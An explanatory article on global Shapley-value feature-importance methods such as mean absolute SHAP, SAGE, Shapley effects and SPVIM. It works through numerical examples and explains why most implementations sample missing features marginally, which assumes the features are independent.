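# Global Shapley value explanations and the feature-independence assumption in their estimation

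## What does a global Shapley explanation compute?

A global Shapley explanation of a predictive model gives each input variable a score, and the scores add up to a single total. The total describes the model's behavior over a whole dataset, such as how much accuracy it gains from its inputs or how widely its output varies. The rule for dividing the total comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns by working together, and researchers in statistics and machine learning later replaced the players with input variables.

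A model here is a function $f$ that turns a row of inputs into a prediction. Each input variable, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, is a feature. A training algorithm fits $f$ to past cases with a recorded outcome $Y$. A loss function scores each prediction against the outcome, with higher scores for worse predictions. Squared error is a common choice when the outcome is a number.

A linear model's coefficients describe how its output depends on each feature. Tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from their parameters, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Shapley methods can explain these models without inspecting the parameters, by withholding some of the inputs and recording how the output changes.

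A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model gave a particular patient a high risk. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across the dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe its aim as finding how much a model relies on each feature overall. The two explanations can differ a good deal. For example, a feature that records a rare disease may decide the prediction for the few patients who have it but contribute almost nothing to accuracy across all the hospital's patients.

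### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Any group of employees, including the empty group, is a coalition $S$. The value function $v$ gives the profit $v(S)$ that each coalition makes. The problem is to decide how much of the full profit each employee should receive when $v$ is known for every coalition.

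Shapley's answer is to look at what an employee adds to each group that lacks them, and to take a weighted average. For $p$ players, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$.

An equivalent way to compute the Shapley value explains the weights in the formula. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe adding the players one at a time in a random order, crediting each with the change in $v$ when it is added, and averaging over all $p!$ orders. The players added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$ in $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!$ of these orders, because the players before $i$ can be in any order, and so can the players after it. The fraction in the formula is therefore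 the probability that exactly the players in $S$ are added before $i$.

For example, suppose a model has two features, and its average loss is 10 with neither feature, 4 with only feature 1, 6 with only feature 2, and 2 with both. Let $v$ be the reduction in loss relative to using neither feature. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(1)=6$, $v(2)=4$ and $v(1,2)=8$.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
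|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 2, then 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The scores are 5 and 3, which add up to the full reduction of 8. Simpler scores do not add up to 8 because the features partly duplicate each other. Scoring each feature by what it achieves alone gives 6 and 4, which is 2 too many because the overlap is counted twice. Scoring each by what the model loses when only that feature is removed gives 4 and 2, which is 2 too few because the overlap is not counted. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally. Covert and colleagues give the extreme case of two perfectly correlated features. Removing either one and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so a leave-one-out study would rate both as unimportant however much predictive power they carry.

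Four properties pin the rule down:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(\text{all features}) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Some sources list more axioms than others, but the lists are equivalent. Sobolev's *Shapley value* uses only three, because its efficiency axiom requires any group that includes every player who makes a difference to receive the full payoff, so a dummy player gets nothing without a separate axiom.

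An exact calculation with $p$ features requires the value of $v$ for all $2^p$ coalitions, which means 1,024 values for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. Software therefore usually samples coalitions or orderings and averages over the sample. Taking more samples improves this approximation but does not resolve the main difficulty, which lies in $v$ itself.

### Why a model has no value for a coalition

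An employer can in principle observe what happens when half the staff stay at home, but we can't run a trained model on half its features. If $f$ takes height, weight and age, it needs all three numbers to return an output. So $v(\{\text{height}\})$ is undefined until someone decides what to put in for weight and age.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) separates this step from two others in 26 explanation methods, describing each method as three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to condense the results into scores. The Shapley value settles only the third choice, and its uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the theorem cannot justify any one way of building $v$ from a model, because different ways give very different scores. The axioms also apply to $v$ rather than $f$, so a feature that $f$ ignores need not be a dummy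 in the game.

The simplest removal rule replaces each removed feature with a fixed number, called a baseline. Zero is often a bad baseline because the scores then depend on how the features are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs. They explain its prediction for the same man under both possible 0/1 codings of gender. The gender feature scores 0 under one coding and −10 under the other, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using each feature's average as the baseline avoids this problem, but it gives the model a gender value between those for male and female.

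One could also train a separate model for every coalition, using only that coalition's features as inputs. Chen and colleagues object that the scores then, strictly speaking, describe those models and not the one being explained.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

The two most common rules keep the original model and replace the missing values with many draws instead of one. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction over those draws. The rules differ in the distribution they draw from.

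Take a person 193 cm tall, and suppose that height is known and weight is missing. Marginal sampling picks people from the dataset at random, whatever their height, and borrows their weights. Some of these weights will be around 50 kg. Conditional sampling borrows weights only from people who are themselves about 193 cm tall, and so nearly all of them will be high. Write $x_S$ for the known values of the case in hand, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ for the missing features, treated as random. Then

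$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Marginal sampling is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional sampling is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie.

Marginal sampling is easy because the draws can come from any stored set of rows. Conditional sampling is harder because few rows may match the conditioned values exactly. In an example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in the data is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average may rest on a single row, that of the person whose prediction is being explained. Conditional sampling therefore usually requires a model of how the features depend on each other.

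A toy dataset shows how far apart the two rules can be. Half the people in it are tall and heavy, the other half short and light, and the model returns 1 for someone tall and heavy and 0 for anyone else. (Sundararajan and Najmi use the same distribution, with abstract features, to make a related point.) For a tall, heavy person the values are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
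| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Height only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional sampling, knowing that a person is tall is enough to determine the model's output, because everyone tall in this dataset is heavy. It is not enough under marginal sampling, because half the sampled weights are light and the model returns 0 for a tall, light person, even though the dataset contains no such person. Both methods still give each feature a score of 0.25, because height and weight play identical roles in this example and symmetry forces an equal split. If a model treats the two features differently, the two methods can also produce different scores.

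Marginal and conditional sampling always give the same values in the first and last rows of the table. When no features are known, both average the model's output over whole rows of the dataset, and when all features are known, there is nothing to fill in. By efficiency, the scores sum to the difference between these two values, so the choice of sampling rule changes how the total is divided among the features but not the total itself.

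This holds because marginal sampling, as defined here, takes all the missing values from one row, which preserves the dependence among them. A cruder variant draws each missing feature separately. In the toy dataset, this combines heights and weights at random, which lowers the average prediction with no features known from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the total to be divided from 0.5 to 0.75.

When do the two rules agree on every coalition? Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, write both as integrals, which makes the comparison short. Each integral averages $f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})$ over the possible values of the missing features. Marginal sampling weights those values by the density $p(x_{\text{rest}})$, conditional sampling by $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$. If the known and the missing features are independent, then learning $x_S$ does not alter the distribution of the rest, so

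$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\text{rest}}),$$

and the two integrals are the same. For a single coalition that is all one needs, and the missing features may depend on each other as strongly as they like. But the Shapley formula runs through every coalition, and to have every possible group of features independent of the remainder is to have all the features independent of one another. Height and weight fail that test, as do income and education, or the temperatures on two successive days. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, accordingly note that the two versions coincide under independence and typically do not in real data.

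When marginal and conditional Shapley values differ, neither is necessarily wrong. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) distinguishes marginal sampling, which describes how the model responds when someone changes a feature, from conditional sampling, which describes effects within the data distribution. Gnasso (2026), who works on the conditional version in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also treats the two as different quantities and declines to call the conditional one better. It is an error, however, to compute marginal values and report them as conditional ones.

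### From one row to a whole dataset

The formulas above give a value to a coalition for one person. The most obvious way to get a global score is to compute local scores for every row and average them, which is how Marzouk and colleagues define a global Shapley value. If the local scores keep their signs, the average can be useless. A feature that raises half the predictions by 10 and lowers the other half by 10 gets a global score of zero. Under conditional sampling, with the model's numerical output as the payoff, every feature gets a score of zero, because the average of $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$ over the dataset equals the mean prediction whichever features are in $S$, so adding a feature doesn't change it.

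There are two common ways around this. The first is to average the absolute values of the local scores, as is often done with SHAP, a family of methods for computing such scores. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, mention an R package, vip, that does this, and observe that the result measures how much the predictions move, not how their accuracy changes. The second is to define $v(S)$ as a property of the dataset from the start, such as the reduction in average loss in the two-feature game. Covert and colleagues do this in their method SAGE. By linearity, the global score for the average loss equals the average of the local scores for each row's loss. These scores can keep their signs, because a feature that pushes predictions up for some people and down for others earns credit in both cases, provided the pushes bring the predictions closer to the truth.

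## What quantity does each global method divide among the features?

The main global methods all use the Shapley formula, but they assign different values to coalitions. Suppose, for example, that house prices depend on floor area $A$ and garden size $G$ through $Y = 3A + 2G$. A model omits garden size and fits a chance pattern in the house numbers $H$, so it predicts $f = 3A + H$. The three features are independent standard normal variables. Marginal and conditional sampling therefore agree, so any differences between the methods' scores come from the quantity each method divides.

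### Mean absolute SHAP

Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a feature's local scores $\phi_i(x)$ over the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \phi_i(X) \rvert .$$

The two most common ways to turn local SHAP values into global ones are the mean absolute SHAP value and the mean squared SHAP value, $\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)^2]$, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026). Scientists often rank features by mean absolute SHAP and discard those at the bottom, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe in general.

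*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) made an early argument for replacing the importance measures built into tree software with mean absolute SHAP. It compares two small models of disease risk. In the first, the risk is 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same except that a cough adds 10. Cough has more influence in the second model, but it scores lower there on two standard measures, the number of splits that use a feature and the "gain", which is the total reduction in error from those splits. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the mean absolute SHAP for cough rises from 20 in the first model to 25 in the second, while fever stays at 20.

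In the house-price model, the local scores are $3A$ for floor area, $H$ for the house number and 0 for the garden. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.80, so the global scores are 2.39, 0.80 and 0. The house number's score is a third of the floor area's, although the house number makes the predictions worse. The score can't reflect this because its formula doesn't include the true price $Y$.

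These scores also have no meaningful total. For each house, the signed scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but their absolute values need not add up to the size of that difference. The three global scores sum to 3.19, while predictions differ from their mean by only 2.52 on average, because positive and negative scores for the same house no longer cancel. Dashboards that convert mean absolute SHAP values into percentages are reporting shares of this total.

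Taking the absolute value of each local score also doesn't prevent every cancellation. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that a feature's contributions to different coalitions can cancel within a single local score. In a model with two features, suppose that learning one of them raises the expected output by 10 when nothing else is known and lowers it by 10 when the other is known. These contributions average to 0, so the feature's local score and its absolute value are both 0.

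For classifiers there is a version that keeps the signs and does have a total. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, take the SHAP values of the probability that the model gives to each case's true label, and average those. A test result that raises the predicted risk for sick patients and lowers it for healthy ones earns credit from both groups. The scores sum to

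$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_Y(X)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_Y(X')\bigr],$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the predicted probability of label $y$ and $X'$ is a random case unrelated to $Y$. The left-hand term is the accuracy the model would have if it picked labels at random according to its own probabilities. If there are two equally common classes and the model gives the true one a probability of 0.8 on average, the features share $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

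### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides the reduction in a model's loss. Covert and colleagues start from the conditional average prediction, $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. A coalition's value is

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function and $f_\varnothing$ is the mean prediction. The scores sum to the loss of the mean prediction minus the loss of the full model. Marginal SAGE replaces the conditional average with a marginal one and has the same total.

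With squared error, predicting the mean for every house gives a loss of 13, which is the variance of the price. The full model's error is $H - 2G$, so its loss is $1 + 4 = 5$, and a reduction in loss of 8 is divided among the features. Floor area scores 9 and the garden scores 0. The house number scores −1 because adding it to any coalition raises the loss by 1. Negative scores are often useful because they mark features that a model would do better without.

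To compute $v_f$, SAGE averages the predictions over the missing values and then computes the loss. If a house sold for 5 and two draws of the missing features give predictions of 3 and 7, the average prediction is 5 and the squared error is 0. Computing the loss for each draw and then averaging would give 4, because it counts the randomness of the draws as error. Permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and records how much the loss rises, also computes the loss before averaging.

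SAGE is also an average of SHAP values, provided that SHAP explains the loss and not the prediction. For a single case $(x, y)$, define the game

$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y).$$

Averaging $v_{x,y}(S)$ over all cases gives $v_f(S)$ for every coalition, so by linearity

$$\phi_i(v_f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{X,Y})\bigr].$$

Take a house with $A = H = G = 1$. Its price is 5 and the model predicts 4. The garden never changes the prediction, so only two features matter:

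| Known features | Prediction | Squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Floor area | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| House number | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 24 |

Floor area scores $(21 + 15)/2 = 18$ and the house number scores $(9 + 3)/2 = 6$. The house number's score is positive because, for this house, it happened to move the prediction towards the true price. For other houses it moves the prediction away from the true price, and its average score over all houses is −1, the same as its SAGE score.

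*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) had already used SHAP values of the loss to monitor a hospital's model and find which features were making its predictions worse over time. Covert and colleagues connected such values to a global game and estimated the global scores directly. In their experiments, computing the same scores by explaining every case and averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as direct estimation.

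Shapley feature importance (SFIMP), which Casalicchio and colleagues introduced in 2019, also divides a fitted model's performance among its features. Burk and colleagues describe SFIMP and SAGE as applications of the same principle and note that SAGE has been more widely adopted.

### Shapley effects

Engineers who simulate a dam or a gas network often want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the uncertainty in the result. This field, sensitivity analysis, has its own Shapley method. A coalition's value is the part of the output's variance that its features explain:

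$$w(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

The scores sum to the full variance of $f(X)$. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Art Owen proposed this value function in 2014, and Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum named the scores Shapley effects in their 2016 paper, *Shapley Effects for Global Sensitivity Analysis*. Unlike the two earlier papers, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) divides by the variance of the output so that the scores sum to 1.

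The house-price model's output has a variance of 10, which splits into 9 for floor area, 1 for the house number and 0 for the garden. These scores add up to the output's variance, whereas mean absolute SHAP scores have no set total. Neither method uses the true price, so both give the house number credit for changing the output.

Shapley effects also divide up the variance that comes from interactions. Let $f = X_1 + X_2X_3$, where the inputs are independent standard normals. The output's variance is 2, and half of it comes from the product. Neither $X_2$ nor $X_3$ explains any of that half alone, but together they explain all of it, so each gets 0.5 and $X_1$ gets 1. Iooss and Prieur give the general rule that, for independent inputs, each interaction's variance is split equally among the features involved. Mean squared SHAP is similar but doesn't follow this rule. In the same example, the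 local score of $X_2$ is $X_2X_3/2$, whose average square is 0.25, so the three mean squared scores sum to 1.5 and leave a quarter of the variance unassigned.

Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another feature can't reduce the variance that the known features explain. Amoukou and Brunel contrast explained variance, which measures how well a coalition of features predicts, with the value function of local SHAP. That function is an expected output, which can be high even when the coalition predicts poorly.

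One could also value a coalition by the variance that remains, on average, when every feature outside it is known, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{\text{rest}})]$. Song, Nelson and Staum proved that this gives the same scores. The remaining variance equals the total variance minus $w(\text{rest})$, so a feature's contribution when it joins the coalition $S$ in the new game equals its contribution in the old game when it joins the other features outside $S$. Reversing the order in which features arrive turns one contribution into the other, which leaves the Shapley value unchanged because it averages over all orders.

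### Methods that refit the model

All the methods so far keep one trained model and fill in its missing inputs. Refitting methods instead train a new model for each coalition and use its performance as the coalition's value. In an early example from 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin measured the importance of predictors in linear regression by fitting a regression on every subset of them. They used each regression's $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance it explains) as the subset's value and applied the Shapley formula. The scores sum to the $R^2$ of the regression on all predictors.

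Their method only credits a feature for what a linear model can do with it. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best straight line is flat and $X$ scores 0, although it determines $Y$ completely. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, remove this restriction. The value function of their Shapley population variable importance measure, or SPVIM, is

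$$v(S) = \max_{g}\; V\bigl(g(X_S)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is a measure of predictive performance, such as $R^2$ or classification accuracy, and $g$ ranges over essentially all functions of the features in $S$. The scores sum to the performance of the best possible model on all features minus that of the best constant prediction.

In the housing example, with $R^2$ as the measure, floor area scores $9/13 \approx 0.69$, the house number 0 and the garden $4/13 \approx 0.31$. The garden has a positive score even though the trained model never uses it, because a good model would use it. SPVIM scores can't be negative, since the best model for a larger coalition can always ignore the extra feature, but estimated scores can fall slightly below zero when the fitted models are imperfect.

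Exact estimation would require training $2^p$ models. Williamson and Feng instead sample coalitions with probabilities based on the Shapley weights and train a model for each distinct one. They then choose the scores by weighted least squares, so that the scores' sums match the measured performances as closely as possible, and derive confidence intervals. The number of draws only needs to grow in proportion to the number of rows in the data, and many draws repeat the same coalitions.

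Burk and colleagues note that an importance score can describe one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the true relationship in the data. SPVIM is designed to describe the true relationship. It suits a hospital deciding which measurements to collect for future patients, while a hospital auditing software it has already bought needs scores for that particular model. When Williamson and Feng estimated which measurements predict death in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar scores, as expected if the scores describe the patients rather than the algorithm.

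Whether a method describes the model or the data depends on more than its value function. Whitehouse and colleagues define SHAP values for the true regression function $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ rather than a trained model, so their mean absolute SHAP describes the data. The table below shows the usual target of each method.

| Method | Value of coalition $S$ | Scores sum to | Explains | Area, house number, garden |
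|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Expected output, for one case at a time | Nothing fixed | A fixed model's output | 2.39, 0.80, 0 |
| Mean SHAP for the true label | Expected probability of the true label | Gain in that probability over an unrelated case | A fixed model's accuracy | (classifiers only) |
| SAGE | Reduction in loss from knowing $S$ | Reduction in loss from all features | A fixed model's accuracy | 9, −1, 0 |
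| Shapley effects | $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])$ | Variance of the output | A fixed model's output | 9, 1, 0 |
| Lipovetsky and Conklin | $R^2$ of a linear regression on $S$ | $R^2$ of the full regression | The data, as far as linear models fit them | 9, 0, 4 |
| SPVIM | Performance of the best model using $S$ | Gain of the best full model over the best constant | The data | 9, 0, 4 |

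The last two rows show the $R^2$ scores multiplied by 13, the variance of the price, to put them on the same scale as SAGE and Shapley effects.

### When the methods agree

Shapley effects are a special case of conditional SAGE. Use squared error, and let the outcome be the model's own output, so that $Y = f(X)$. Then

$$v_f(S) = \mathrm{Var}(f(X)) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_S)\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr) = w(S).$$

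The middle step is the law of total variance, which splits a variance into the part that $X_S$ explains and the part that remains. Gnasso calls this case conditional SAGE. The coalition values there run from $-\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$ to 0 instead of from 0 to $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$, but this constant shift doesn't change the differences between coalitions, so the scores stay the same. For the model $2X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ with independent standard normal features, the scores are 4, 1 and 1, respectively. Because "SAGE" can refer to this case, readers need to check whether the loss in a paper compares predictions with real outcomes or with the model's own output.

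Conditional SAGE also agrees with refitting if the model is as good as it can be. For squared error, the best model is $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging it over the missing features gives

$$f^*_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S],$$

which is the best prediction anyone can make from $X_S$. Filling in the missing features of the one optimal model thus gives the same predictions as training an optimal model for each coalition. The value of $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$, which is also its value under Shapley effects, so SAGE, Shapley effects and the refitting target all coincide. In the housing example, a model that had learned $3A + 2G$ would score 9, 0 and 4 under all three. A trained model only approximates $f^*$, but *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) confirms that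 conditional SAGE converges to the refitting target if the model's mean squared distance from $f^*$ shrinks to zero.

The agreement holds only with conditional sampling and a suitable loss. When features are dependent, a marginal average of $f^*$ is generally not the best prediction from $X_S$. With absolute error, the best prediction is a conditional median, and an average of medians need not be the median of the combined group. Whitehouse and colleagues blur the distinction between SAGE and SPVIM by giving both the same best-model value function. Covert and colleagues define that function, but they build SAGE on $v_f$.

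Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is suitable. It charges the model $-\log f(y \mid x)$ when the true label is $y$, and the best model outputs the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Its average over the missing features is $p(y \mid x_S)$, and the expected loss is the entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty that remains about the label once $X_S$ is known. A coalition's value is therefore

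$$v_{f^*}(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

the mutual information between the label and the known features. When feature $i$ joins $S$, it adds $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information it provides beyond what $S$ already provides. Its SAGE score is the Shapley-weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions, and so cannot be negative.

These averages do not show whether two features duplicate each other's information or are informative only together. Let $Y$ be a fair coin flip, worth one bit. If both features are copies of $Y$, each scores half a bit. Each also scores half a bit if the features are independent fair coin flips and $Y$ records whether they match, even though neither alone gives any information about $Y$. Dropping one feature loses no information about $Y$ in the first case but loses the whole bit in the second.

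Frye and colleagues used survey data about drug use to check the link between conditional Shapley values and refitting. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, each recording the use of another drug. These features have few possible combinations, so they could estimate the conditional distributions directly from the data. They then trained a separate forest for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. The conditional scores of the single original forest agreed with the scores from the refitted forests.

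### SAGE's original tests

The 2020 paper that introduced SAGE tested whether the summed scores of a set of features predict how well a new model performs with only that set. Covert and colleagues used five datasets, including records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls (16 features), gene activity in breast cancer patients (50 genes) and MNIST's handwritten digits (784 pixels). For each dataset, they drew 5,000 random subsets of features (1,500 for MNIST), retrained a model on each subset, and measured the correlation between the models' performance and the summed scores.

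| Method | Bank | Bike rental | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Each feature alone | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Retraining without one feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE performed best on three datasets, but by at most 0.002 over the next-best method. Only retraining without one feature did clearly worse, mainly on datasets with many features. Removing one pixel out of 784 hardly affects a retrained model, so the pixel scores from this method are mostly noise.

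The design of the test may explain some of the near-ties. Covert and colleagues chose the size of each subset at random, from very small to nearly complete. Larger subsets have larger sums under any method with mostly positive scores, and they also tend to give better models, so much of the correlation could come from size alone. The low figures for MNIST are probably due to neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information. Performance should therefore rise quickly with the first few dozen pixels and then level off, and no sum of fixed scores can follow such a curve.

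The tests also used marginal sampling, although the paper defines SAGE with conditional sampling. They therefore don't check the equivalence with refitting, which holds only for the conditional version.

On MNIST, Covert and colleagues also retrained models on the pixels that each method ranked highest or lowest. SAGE was best at finding useful pixels, and scoring each pixel alone was best at finding useless ones. In another experiment, they corrupted the bank's test data by shifting the month by one or by recording the length of each call in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell, and comparing SAGE scores before and after the change revealed which feature was responsible. A refitting method would have missed the fault if it had trained its models on the altered data, because a shifted month carries as much information as the original and a new model would learn the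 new coding.

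## Why do most implementations treat the features as independent?

Researchers often define a score with conditional sampling but compute it with marginal sampling, as in SAGE's original tests. They do this mainly for practical reasons. Marginal sampling needs only a dataset, while conditional sampling requires estimating conditional distributions first.

### The cost of conditioning

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and each one except the empty and full coalitions needs its own conditional distribution. For 20 features, that makes 1,048,574 distributions, each of which changes with the values of the known features.

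As the earlier height example showed, few rows match the known values exactly. Chen and colleagues point out that accepting near matches, such as everyone within 0.025 feet of a given height, does not fully solve the problem. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 rows and divides each feature into ten bins with equal numbers of rows. If the features are independent, about 1,000 rows match a given case on one feature, 100 on two, 10 on three and 1 on four. Correlation slows the decline, but the matches still run out when there are dozens of features.

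The alternative to assuming independence is to model how the features depend on each other. There are several ways to do this, and each adds its own error. That error is hard to measure because the true conditional expectations are known only for simple synthetic data.

Marginal sampling avoids all of this. Its estimate of a coalition's value is an average over $K$ background rows:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

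The analyst can use the same rows for every coalition, and the estimate is unbiased if those rows are a random sample of the data. The only decisions are how many rows to use and how to pick them. Chen and colleagues advise picking rows at random when using many, and using clustering to cover the data when using few.

### Conditional definitions, marginal approximations

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They defined a coalition's value as a conditional expectation. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, replaces this value in two steps, which Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum set out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019):

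$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, or nearly so. The second replaces an expectation with a sample average. Using more background rows reduces the error from the second step but not the error from the first.

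Kernel SHAP also has to avoid evaluating all $2^d$ coalitions, so it samples some of them and fits the scores by weighted least squares, as SPVIM does. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland treat this step separately from the estimate of $v(S)$. The independence assumption only enters that estimate, so they could replace it with a conditional estimate and keep the least-squares step. Their work became the basis of the R package shapr.

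SAGE has a similar history. One reason Covert and colleagues give for defining it conditionally is that the conditional average $f_S$ stays as close as possible to the original model. For any function $g$ of the known features,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f_S(X_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_S(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g$ equals $f_S$. Any other way of removing features, including marginal sampling, gives predictions that are further from the model's on average. Covert and colleagues therefore warn that marginal sampling may exaggerate how much the model's performance drops when it loses a feature. They used it anyway because it was practical, and they encouraged work that would make it unnecessary.

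Some researchers have since argued that marginal sampling is the right choice, not just easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend it on causal grounds.

### SAGE's algorithm

The algorithm starts by computing the model's mean prediction over the dataset. It then makes $n$ passes, each with the following steps:

1. Draw a case $(x, y)$ from the data and record the loss of the mean prediction for it.
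2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
3. Add the next feature in the ordering to the known set $S$.
4. Draw $m$ sets of values for the features that are still missing, and run the model on each set together with the case's own values for the known features.
5. Average the $m$ predictions and compute the loss of this average.
6. Credit the new feature with the drop in loss since the previous recorded loss. The credit is negative if the loss rose.
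7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until all the features are known.

A feature's score is its average credit over the $n$ passes.

Suppose the house-price model is again $f = 3A + H$, and a house with $A = H = G = 1$ has a price of 5. The ordering is house number, floor area, garden, and $m = 2$. The two background rows drawn in the first round have floor areas of 0.5 and −0.5.

| Feature added | Predictions | Average | Squared error | Credit |
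|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean prediction | 0 | 25 | |
| House number | 2.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Floor area | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Garden | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 24, the difference between the first loss and the last, because the losses in between cancel. The same cancellation happens in every pass, so even after a few passes, the scores add up exactly to the average reduction in loss for the cases drawn so far.

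With $d$ features and $m$ draws, each pass needs about $d \times m$ model runs, or 2,000 for 20 features and 100 draws. The number of runs per pass therefore grows linearly with the number of features rather than exponentially.

The choice between marginal and conditional sampling affects only step 4. Covert and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the conditional SAGE scores if the draws in that step come from the true conditional distribution. With marginal draws, it converges to the Shapley values of a different game.

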